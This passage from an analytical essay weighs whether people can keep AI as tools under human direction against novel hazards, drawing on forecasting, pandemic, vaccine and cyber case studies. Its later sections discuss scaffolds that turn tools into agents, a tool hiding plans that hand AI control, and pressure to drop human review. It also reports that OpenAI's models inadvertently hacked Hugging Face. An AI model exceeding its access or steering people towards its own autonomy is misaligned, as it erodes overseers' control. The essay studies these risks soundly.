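Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI systems, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They tested the physics-based ensemble both with and without a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

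| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one forecast, 3 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Records occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted. Correcting the ensemble reduced the number of complete misses but led it to forecast too many records. The AI ensembles missed few records and did not overstate how often they would occur.

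The AI advantage partly disappeared when Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with a different reconstruction of the weather. It returned when they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, although WeatherNext 2's improvement for records three days ahead was then only 10%. Their study covers one year and one variable, and they say it doesn't rule out limits to extrapolation. The records were local, so a model could presumably have learned about temperatures like many of these from hotter places. The result is still important because forecasters would otherwise use the physics-based ensemble.

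Results for tropical cyclones are similar, but with a clearer weakness. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds.

Google DeepMind largely overcame this weakness by adding specialised data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model called WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the physics-based ensemble. It also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model. Forecasters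 at the US National Hurricane Center now use it alongside other models and decide what to tell the public. A small amount of the right data can therefore greatly improve a general model, but for a novel hazard somebody would first have to collect that data.

### Moving to a new task

Aurora, a foundation model for the atmosphere and oceans, performs well on several kinds of forecasting. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, first trained it on more than a million hours of mostly atmospheric data, then adapted it to four tasks. It matched or beat the leading physics-based system on 74% of the air pollution measures and 86% of the ocean wave measures. It also beat seven forecasting centres at predicting cyclone tracks up to five days ahead, and beat the best conventional models on 92% of the measures for detailed weather forecasts.

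The air pollution results are the most relevant to novel hazards, because good data were scarce. The main dataset began only in October 2017, and the researchers had to add older, lower-quality data. Starting from the general model reduced errors by an average of 54% compared with training a new model from scratch. What the general model had learned about how air moves evidently helped it predict pollution, which also depends on chemistry and human activity.

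To adapt Aurora, people chose the tasks, assembled the data and ran the extra training, and the model then returned forecasts on request. Scimex's *AI beats existing methods of predicting weather* reports that each experiment took four to eight weeks, compared with years to develop a conventional model, but that this speed was possible only because traditional forecasting had already produced the data. In a crisis, Aurora's approach could save a lot of time once people had some measurements of the new problem.

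People can also use weather models to look for dangers in advance. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm turned west and struck the American East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Planners could use such scenarios to test flood defences against storms that have never happened. But a model that tends to underestimate unfamiliar extremes may also produce scenarios that are too mild.

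### AI and a new virus

The COVID-19 pandemic was an early test of AI against a new disease. In 2020 researchers rushed to build systems that could recognise it in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of that year and examined the 62 that passed their quality screening. None of these described a model fit for potential clinical use.

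One reason was that the images of patients with and without COVID-19 often came from different places. If one hospital supplied all the positive images and marked its X-rays distinctively, a model could score almost perfectly by recognising the hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* calls this close to the worst case for misleading data. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later tested many of the models on independent hospital data and found them less accurate than first reported.

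Today's general models are far more capable than these narrow ones, but they could exploit the same shortcut. The cause of the failure would recur in any new outbreak, because the first data on a new disease come from whichever hospitals happen to have patients. Someone has to notice that the data are misleading, which requires knowing how people collected them.

EVEscape, which predicts the mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, was much more successful. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, broke the problem into three parts and multiplied the results:

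P(escape) = P(the virus still works) × P(antibodies can reach the site) × P(the change disrupts their grip)

A mutation that cripples the virus gets a score near zero, even if it would hide the virus well from antibodies. The score's first term comes from a neural network trained on the genetic sequences of related viruses. The other two terms come from the shape of the viral protein and the chemical change the mutation causes.

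Thadani and colleagues trained EVEscape on coronavirus sequences available before January 2020, then checked its predictions for the part of the pandemic virus that attaches to human cells. By May 2023, half of its top predicted mutations had appeared in the pandemic. The figure was 46% for laboratory experiments with antibodies from infected or vaccinated people, but researchers could not complete those until about 17 months into the pandemic. A later paper, *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, applied a stricter test, counting only mutations found in more than 1,000 viral strains. Of EVEscape's top predictions, 33% met that standard, compared with 15% for the earliest experiments.

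EVEscape has no agency, and it succeeded on data collected after its training data. It returns a list of scores, and people decide which mutations to study or design vaccines against. People also supplied much of the insight by choosing the three terms. The test was retrospective, however, and the researchers already knew a good deal about how the virus had evolved when they designed EVEscape. SARS-CoV-2 also had known relatives in the training data. For a virus with no known relatives, there would be little data to train the first term on.

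### New treatments and hypotheses

General language models can connect fields that a specialised model such as EVEscape keeps separate. In *The Virtual Lab*, Swanson, Zou and colleagues used one to play a principal investigator who leads a team of specialists, including a chemist, a computer scientist and a critic. They asked the system to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to recent variants of SARS-CoV-2. It devised a method that combined three existing protein-design programs and produced 92 designs.

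CZ Biohub, the research institute where some of the work took place, says this took the AI team only a few days. Two designs showed particular promise in laboratory tests against newer variants. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study, all 92 designs were modified versions of four known nanobodies. The system therefore started close to solutions people had already found, and it needed many attempts to get two good designs.

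The Virtual Lab was much more agentic than a weather model. According to Stanford University (2025), a person set the scientific challenge and the AI leader decided what expertise the project needed. James Zou, one of the study's senior authors, describes the system as "mostly autonomous" in IndiaAI's *Stanford researchers create virtual lab with AI scientists to automate scientific discovery*. People gave general feedback and carried out the experiments. The Virtual Lab is therefore good evidence for breadth but weak evidence for the strict middle path, although a scientist could presumably have consulted the same models one at a time, with more effort.

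One of two well-known results from Google's Co-Scientist concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and may help to spread antibiotic resistance. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a question from José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues, who wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in so many bacterial species. Co-Scientist proposed that cf-PICIs attach to tails from a variety of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which would let them enter new hosts. Penadés's group had already reached that answer through experiments it had not yet published.

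An important part of the answer was already in print. In 2023 Penadés and colleagues had published a paper on how this family of DNA elements spreads by taking tails from phages. Co-Scientist still had to suggest that tails from different phages could explain the wide range of hosts. People had identified the puzzle, chosen the question and done the experiments that confirmed the answer. Co-Scientist combined known facts in a useful way, perhaps as scientists did when they recognized the danger of mirror life.

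In the second result, Co-Scientist proposed and ranked possible drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that Gary Peltz studies at Stanford. The targets were among the proteins that control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at some of them reduced fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate in organoids, which are small clumps of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory. This is stronger evidence than agreement with an existing answer, because the tests could have shown that the drugs didn't work. But Peltz's team had to build the organoids and run the tests, and the results may not hold in patients.

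Researchers have tested Co-Scientist's suggestions for leukaemia drugs in laboratory cells, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake these ideas worth testing for broader discoveries. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a system that combined text mining with other data to pick a protein called TNIK as a drug target, and that project has gone further, reaching the second of the three usual phases of clinical trials.

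### Whether skill requires contact with real problems

A sceptic might say that people learn to solve problems by struggling with them, so a model that has only processed records of other people's work will fail when something new happens. The FourCastNet experiment partly supports this view, because the model trained without strong tropical storms couldn't work out from weaker ones how a strong storm behaves.

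But other results show that the contact can be indirect. FourCastNet could use storms from another ocean, and Co-Scientist could use other people's published experiments. EVEscape learned from the sequences of viruses that had survived, which are in effect the results of a vast number of natural trials. Physics-based forecasts rely on even less direct contact, because scientists worked out the underlying equations mostly from ordinary conditions, and the equations still hold in a record heatwave. Success seems to depend on whether someone has encountered the relevant mechanism and recorded it in a form the model can use.

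A stronger version of the objection is that many lessons never get recorded. Scientists publish far more of their successes than their failures, and much of the skill of running an experiment is hard to write down. A model trained on the literature may suggest approaches that any experienced virologist would know don't work. That is a good reason to keep experienced people involved, as the middle path already requires.

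Human experts are in much the same position as the model when a hazard involves a mechanism nobody has seen before. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, did not foresee how lithium-7 would react. Experts and the model would both have to test whether their answers were right, and the speed of that testing would limit how quickly they made progress.

### Confidence where data are thin

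General models will sometimes fail on unfamiliar problems, so people need to know when to trust them. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration helps people judge how much to rely on a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecaster well informed, because someone who always quotes the historical average can be calibrated too.

Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a disaster struck. On average, it is worth ordering if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the true chance is 2% but a model puts it at 0.1%, officials won't order the evacuation when they should. With a familiar hazard, they could compare the model's past forecasts with what happened and correct for its bias, as Wessel and colleagues did for the physics-based ensemble using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. A novel hazard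 has no such history, so they must rely much more on the confidence the model reports. If the model reports its uncertainty accurately, they can also use it to decide where to take more measurements before committing to a plan.

Small probabilities are especially difficult to check. If a model correctly gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each, there is still about a 37% chance that none of them will happen. Seeing none of them happen is therefore weak evidence about whether the true figure is 1% or somewhat higher. Wessel and colleagues could measure calibration for heat records only because there were hundreds of thousands of cases in a year. Expressing a small probability can also take a lot of computing. If an ensemble has 50 equally weighted forecasts, the lowest chance it can give above zero is 2%. Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 forecasts were much more useful than 50 for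 people who would want to act on a very small risk.

However, running more forecasts with the same model doesn't supply knowledge it lacks. All 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee from the version trained without strong storms wrongly kept it well below Category 5. Neither varying the starting conditions nor retraining the same design could reveal what was missing from the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that different AI weather models also tended to err on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

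Comparing models built in different ways is more informative. Alet and colleagues report that their AI model's errors were often less correlated with physics-based models' errors than those models' errors were with each other. Adding the AI model's forecasts to an average of existing hurricane forecasts made the wind forecasts about 6% more accurate, even though the existing average outperformed the AI model alone at longer range. EVEscape and the laboratory experiments each identified more than 40 pandemic mutations that the other missed. When such methods disagree, people have a reason to investigate, but agreement is less reassuring if every method omits the same mechanism.

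Developers could also test a model's confidence before a crisis by leaving a whole class of known hazards out of its training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones. For example, developers could train a biology model without any data on coronaviruses and then ask it about them. It would probably get many answers wrong, but it matters more whether the model was less confident in those answers.

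## Whether people can direct the response fast enough

The fourth premise of the middle path is that people can direct the response in time. They lose time whenever the work waits for them to read a tool's result, argue about it and decide what to do. How much this delay matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes and how fast the hazard grows.

### What a pause for approval costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a share f of the time goes on a part that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

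1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Removing the part altogether makes f/s zero, so the largest possible gain is 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a vaccine takes 100 days to develop and human decisions account for 10 of them. Removing those decisions leaves 90 days, which makes the response at most 1.11 times as fast. Now suppose a program needs one minute to block an attack on a computer network, and a manager needs 60 minutes to approve the block. Removing the approval cuts the response from 61 minutes to one, making it 61 times as fast. The manager's approval takes much less time than the vaccine decisions, but it makes up a far larger share of the total response time.

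Even when the ratio is small, the delay can do a lot of harm. If an epidemic doubles every five days, ten days of deliberation quadruple the number of people who have caught the disease by the time the vaccine arrives. The ratio also grows as tools improve. If machines cut the other 90 days of vaccine work to 9, the same 10 days of decisions would take up more than half of the response, and removing them would make it 2.1 times as fast. But these calculations assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends. Regulators who review trial data as they come in add much less delay than the total time they spend working.

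### Physical hazards and the pace of testing

For most physical hazards, the slow part is validation, which means checking by real-world tests or by proof whether a proposed answer is right. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI has made ideas easy to produce in large numbers, while tests remain slow and expensive. Co-Scientist took two days to reach the answer that Penadés's group had spent most of a decade working out, but the evidence for it still came from the group's experiments.

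Automated laboratories may help, but they are expensive and suit only some fields, and cells still need time to grow. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, so more hypotheses could just make the queue longer. The main exceptions are mathematics and computer science, where a computer can often do the checking. Google DeepMind has an interest in promoting its tools, which makes its account of what they can't speed up more credible.

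Vaccines provide the clearest figures. The first COVID-19 vaccine received authorisation 326 days after scientists released the genetic sequence of the virus. This was extraordinarily fast, but countries had recorded about 1.6 million deaths by then. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* cites modelling it commissioned from Imperial College London, which found that vaccines available that quickly could have averted 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) divides the time roughly like this:

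| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | 30 days | Developers adapt a prototype vaccine and make the first batches |
| Evidence | 60 days | Researchers test the vaccine in a growing number of people |
| Filing | 10 days | Regulators complete their review and decide |

If a prototype for the virus already exists, CEPI thinks developers could design the new version in two days. An AI that designed it instantly would make the whole response only 1.02 times as fast. AI could save more time in the testing stage, where halving the 60 days would make the response 1.43 times as fast. Researchers traditionally wait 14 to 21 days to observe a full immune response, and AI might help them find an earlier sign that a vaccine works. In 2022, however, CEPI thought gaps in biological knowledge were a bigger obstacle to finding such a sign than computing was.

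The last 10 days fit the first calculation fairly well, and they are already short because CEPI wants regulators to review the data throughout the trial. But much of the planned time saving depends on another human decision. CEPI estimated that developers could get to 250–300 days by combining the best existing practices and still complete the large Phase III trials that measure protection against disease. Getting to 100 days would require regulators to let the people at highest risk have a vaccine once it produced a promising immune response, before those trials had shown how well it worked. Sarah Gilbert, a co-creator of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, makes this point in CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*.

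An AI could decide sooner whether to use a vaccine during an epidemic, but it would have just as little evidence. Someone would still have to weigh the harm a poorly tested vaccine might do against the harm from the epidemic. People are slow to decide in this case partly because they learn more by waiting.

The 100-day plan is also least likely to work for the most novel diseases. It relies on prototypes for related viruses, and CEPI's timelines range from 100 days to more than 300. CEPI also warns that developers may be unable to make vaccines quickly for some pathogens, as experience with HIV suggests. There would presumably be no prototype for a mirror bacterium. The 100 days begin only when someone recognises the threat, and CEPI worries that governments might hold back an alert for fear that other countries will close their borders. This could be the most damaging human delay, and automating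 vaccine approval would not shorten it.

### Digital hazards and the cost of haste

An attacker can use the same software flaw against thousands of targets within minutes, and a defender can send out a repair almost as fast. Neither needs weeks of laboratory work, so human approval may well be the slowest step.

AI is now speeding up both attackers and defenders. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that AI recently helped people find serious flaws in PHP and Java, two programming languages that websites and large companies depend on. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told them that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. They also cite a Google report that attackers use language models to take security patches apart and work out what each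 one repairs. Releasing a patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone slow to install it.

Several organisations expect much worse cyberattacks soon. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on places such as hospitals and water treatment plants. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These are forecasts, and some of the companies sell the technology they are warning about. They also don't include how many minutes a typical attack or repair takes, so we can't use them to judge when an hour's wait for approval is too long.

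Hurried repairs also do damage. In November 2026 a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went offline during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after technicians patched the PHP flaws. Microsoft traced part of its own outage that month to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun to install over the summer. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

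How fast to respond depends on the risks of waiting and of acting too soon. Suppose a hospital could install a patch today or spend a day testing it first. If the chance of an attack during that day is 1%, and an attack would cost $10 million, waiting costs $100,000 on average. If testing lowers the chance of a $1 million outage by five percentage points, it saves $50,000 on average, so the hospital should install the patch at once. But if the chance of an attack is only 0.1%, waiting costs $10,000 on average, and the hospital should test first. It could also try the patch on a few unimportant computers first, which would catch some of the problems without leaving the other computers exposed for as long.

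### A weakness in the internet's encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time. Quantum computers might eventually solve some of them, so the American standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems. Governments and companies were already moving to these standards when AI became good at finding weaknesses in encryption.

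An early sign came in July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering as another post-quantum standard. The model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No live system was affected, so nothing needed repair.

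The next discovery was far more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did alone.

People handled the response. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.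 Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years, brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

Suppose that finding the weaknesses took 60 hours, as with HAWK, and that replacing the encryption takes six months. Finding the weaknesses instantly would make the whole response only about 1% faster. Most of the time is spent identifying which programs and devices use the old mathematics and then replacing it. AI tools could probably speed up much of this work. But a mistake could lock an organisation out of its own systems, so people have good reason to check the changes before they go live.

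The response also had a long head start, because many people were already changing their encryption to prepare for quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the federal deadline for the transition from 2035 to 2030. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. In July Willison (2026) had quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because so many people were already making this change. Their preparation for quantum computers turned out to help against weaknesses that they hadn't known about.

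This was partly luck. In the same week, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Otto reports that the research doesn't break them in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. (Otto links the NSA's warning to this research, but both Whitehouse and the joint statement treat the two discoveries as unrelated.) If the serious weaknesses had been in the new standards, years of preparation would have been much less useful. The NSA's advice therefore stresses making encryption easy to replace, whichever method an organisation uses, which is close to what Wildavsky meant by resilience.

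The response was already too late for some information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect copies they have already taken, and a faster decision in December would not have changed that.

### Opponents who adapt

Defenders had time to consult one another about the encryption weaknesses, apparently because they found them before anyone had used them in an attack. They have much less time against an attacker who is already inside a network and keeps changing methods. Suppose the attacker switches to a new method every ten minutes, and the defenders take 61 minutes to respond to each one, as in the earlier calculation. By the time they block the first method, the attacker has changed methods six times. Amdahl's law understates this problem, because a response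 that always arrives after the attacker has moved on may achieve nothing.

In the contest between submarines and radar in the Second World War, each move took months, and people could direct both sides. A hostile AI agent could make each move in seconds, run many copies of itself, and learn from every failure, which makes it the hardest opponent for the middle path. A worrying case has already occurred without hostile intent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. If a company can be too slow to stop its own models, other people would presumably find it harder to stop a criminal's agent.

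One answer is to let narrow automatic defences act immediately, within limits that people set beforehand. A circuit breaker, for example, cuts the current without waiting for anyone's approval. Similarly, a hospital might let a program disconnect any computer that suddenly starts copying thousands of patient records, for up to an hour, but never a computer that controls a ventilator. Staff would have decided in advance, without time pressure, when to disconnect a computer, and could use the hour to investigate and make the harder decision about what to do next. This goes slightly beyond the strictest form of the middle path because the program acts on the world, but the program needs no general intelligence and has no aims outside its one task.

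Such a defence can work against an unfamiliar kind of attack, because disconnecting a computer doesn't require a diagnosis. It protects the hospital much as quarantine does. Automatic updates similarly save time at the repair stage. Whitehouse expected people whose devices update themselves to receive the new encryption without doing anything, so one decision by a software company can cover millions of devices.

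The limits have to allow for false alarms. Suppose a program checks a million connections a day, of which 10 are attacks, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches every attack, it will block about 1,000 harmless connections along with the 10 hostile ones, so about 99% of its actions will be mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake delays someone by a few minutes, but it would be disastrous if the program erased files or struck back at the supposed attacker.

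A clever opponent can also exploit fixed limits. It might copy records slowly enough to stay below the threshold, or set off so many alarms that the hospital disconnects itself. People can adjust the limits afterwards, but then the defence again depends partly on how fast they do it. And engineers can't safely pause some systems, such as a city's electricity supply, while they decide what to do.

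The fourth premise is therefore most doubtful when an opponent adapts faster than people can revise the limits and there is no safe way to keep the situation stable in the meantime. Defenders might then need an AI agent that chooses its own countermeasures. They could confine it to one network and keep the power to shut it down, so they wouldn't be relying on autonomous superintelligence. But they would still be giving up the strict middle path for that hazard, and competition could push them to give the agent more freedom than the danger requires.

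### Whether people decide well

Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if the person improves the decision or has some other good reason to make it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone, and the two together.

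On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks that the same researchers set up in the same way. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. It was also right 73% of the time when classifying pictures of birds, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people using the AI 90%. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

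A careful reviewer can raise an AI's error rate. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. The remaining errors affect 2.5% of cases and the bad overrulings add 4.75%, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 7.3%. If the reviewer wrongly overruled only 1% of the correct answers, the rate would fall to about 3.5%. These rates don't measure how serious the errors are, so a reviewer who adds several small mistakes but prevents one catastrophe may still be well worth having.

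These findings are a problem for the middle path because AI has become much more capable since 2023 and probably now outperforms people on many more tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference on average, which is also discouraging because good calibration may be of little use if people don't know how to act on it.

However, most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, which people dealing with a novel hazard rarely have. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did better than either alone by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, but the gain was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out any task that people or the AI couldn't attempt alone. Diagnosing an unfamiliar disease may well be such a task, if the AI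 has read more papers than any doctor but a person has to examine the patients.

A newer example suggests that tests can make up for some weaknesses in human judgement. In the liver fibrosis research, Gary Peltz drew on decades of experience to choose two drugs to compare with Co-Scientist's three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of his choices worked, while two of Co-Scientist's did. If Peltz had overruled the AI, he would have missed both useful drugs, but he tested all five. Five drugs are far too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist generally chooses better drugs, but the example suggests that people should test a model's surprising suggestions where they can, and not rely only on whether an expert finds them plausible.

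In an emergency there may be no time for that. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often rely too heavily on AI, accepting its suggestions without looking for further information, while others dismiss good advice because they dislike automation. Time pressure would probably make over-reliance worse. A tired official who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row is unlikely to examine the next one closely, so the approval delays the response without adding much protection. An organisation could check for this by occasionally including a recommendation it knows is wrong and recording how often its reviewers notice.

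Organisations could also give the AI only the parts of the work it does better and leave the rest to people. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found had assigned separate parts in advance like this. The average result was positive, at 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

Over time, people may lose the ability to direct the work at all. Google DeepMind warns that AI agents could "de-skill" young scientists before they develop the judgement to use such systems well. Non-agentic tools could have the same effect if they did most of the reasoning. This decline is predicted and has not yet been measured, but it would be serious for novel hazards, because people would most need independent judgement when the model's training data contained nothing similar. Google DeepMind suggests that science students should do some of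 their work without AI, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. Health agencies could likewise run some outbreak exercises without AI, which would also show how they would cope if the model failed or an attacker disabled it.

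## Whether tools would stay tools

The fifth premise of the middle path is that tools would stay tools. Training can make a system somewhat agentic, and people can also turn a finished tool into an agent without retraining it. They might do so because it is easy, because their competitors have done it, or because an emergency seems to leave no time for anything else.

### Adding a scaffold

Suppose a health agency has a model that writes excellent plans but can't carry them out. A programmer could turn it into an agent just by putting it in a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries that step out, for instance through an email account or a laboratory's ordering system. The scaffold stops when the model's output indicates that the goal has been reached.

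A basic scaffold needs perhaps a few dozen lines of code and no knowledge of epidemics, because the model supplies that. A reliable one takes more work, since it has to handle errors and records too long for the model to read. But the same scaffold works with better planners, so as tools improve, converting them into agents gets no harder and the resulting agents get more powerful.

Programmers also share the software that connects models to other systems. Much of it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from November 2024, and a developer can often install a connector, such as one that controls a web browser, with a single command. Merlin Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that a system's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which connectors it has. For example, the programming assistant Claude Code can ask for permission before taking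 a risky step, but its user can turn those requests off.

Success with tools could make later agents more dangerous. If developers build agents first, the early ones will presumably plan badly, and people can learn from their failures while the damage is small. But if excellent planning tools already exist, the first agents can use them and be highly capable from the start. This is a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates before anyone has the software to exploit it.

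An agent may also gain more from a planning tool than people do. Suppose people plan at level 10 on some scale, and an early agent plans at level 4 by itself. A tool that plans at level 9 would help people little but would more than double the agent's ability. A tool at level 12 would raise people by two levels and the agent by eight.

It seems unwise for developers to speed up agents and hold back planning tools so that the two improve together. Doing so would take good tools away from people facing a novel hazard in exchange for warnings that they might ignore. Developers have also been building agents alongside planners for several years, so much of the overhang has never built up. The overhang would be more worrying if governments banned agents for decades while tools kept improving, because anyone who broke the ban would then have a very capable agent almost at once.

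### When the best plan is an agent

A tool AI could even recommend that its users turn it into an agent, as Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose officials ask for the best plan to contain an outbreak with the resources their agency controls. These include money, staff and political influence, but also the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. Armstrong reasons that for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The recommendation might be less explicit, such as copying the software into another system or having staff consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

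One objection is that a tool can propose a plan without pursuing it. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent to carry on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and the plan can still turn it into an agent.

Both points seem right. A system is still a tool if it ranks "connect the AI to the ordering system" first because that would be fastest, and would do so however officials were likely to react. Officials can then refuse the plan. Armstrong also raises the possibility that the system would hide this part of its plan, but a system that chooses its words to get a plan adopted is already an agent by the definition used here. His argument better supports the claim that accurate advice will often favour automation. Officials could tell the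 tool to leave out any plan that gives an AI control. That should remove the obvious ones, but a complicated plan might give an AI control without anyone noticing.

Another commenter asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more agentic when each small change seems like a good idea at the time. Such small changes are probably the most likely way for a tool to become an agent. The health agency might end up with an agent that nobody decided to build if it first let its model fetch data, then draft emails, then send the routine ones, and then reorder supplies that cost less than $500.

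### Competition

Gwern Branwen makes the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people mostly want results, and advice is only a substitute. Someone who asks for a route, for example, wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving there. An agent supplies the result, so it will tend to replace a tool unless the agent is considerably worse.

Human review also limits speed. If it takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, then by Amdahl's law the firm can at most double its speed while it keeps the reviewer. A competitor without a reviewer can win even with a slightly worse program, but people may then be unable to step in when something goes wrong. Gwern's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

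Chess shows how the value of human judgement can decline. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly chose among the suggestions of several programs. According to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007. People therefore remained useful for roughly ten years after a computer first beat the world champion in a match, in 1997. Their main remaining job is to prepare openings.

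Chess favours programs over people, though, because a program can practise millions of games, the rules never change and a loss harms nobody. None of this is true of a novel hazard. Military drones are a closer comparison, since mistakes kill people. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that their workload was leading them to approve decisions without really checking them. If so, an organisation can formally keep a person in the loop long after that person has stopped making the decisions.

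The change can also happen without users noticing. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a person would watch next, and later adopted a reinforcement-learning method. Viewers still choose from a list of suggestions, so the system looks like a tool. But training can now reward it for what viewers do after they see the list.

Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

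### How strong the pull is now

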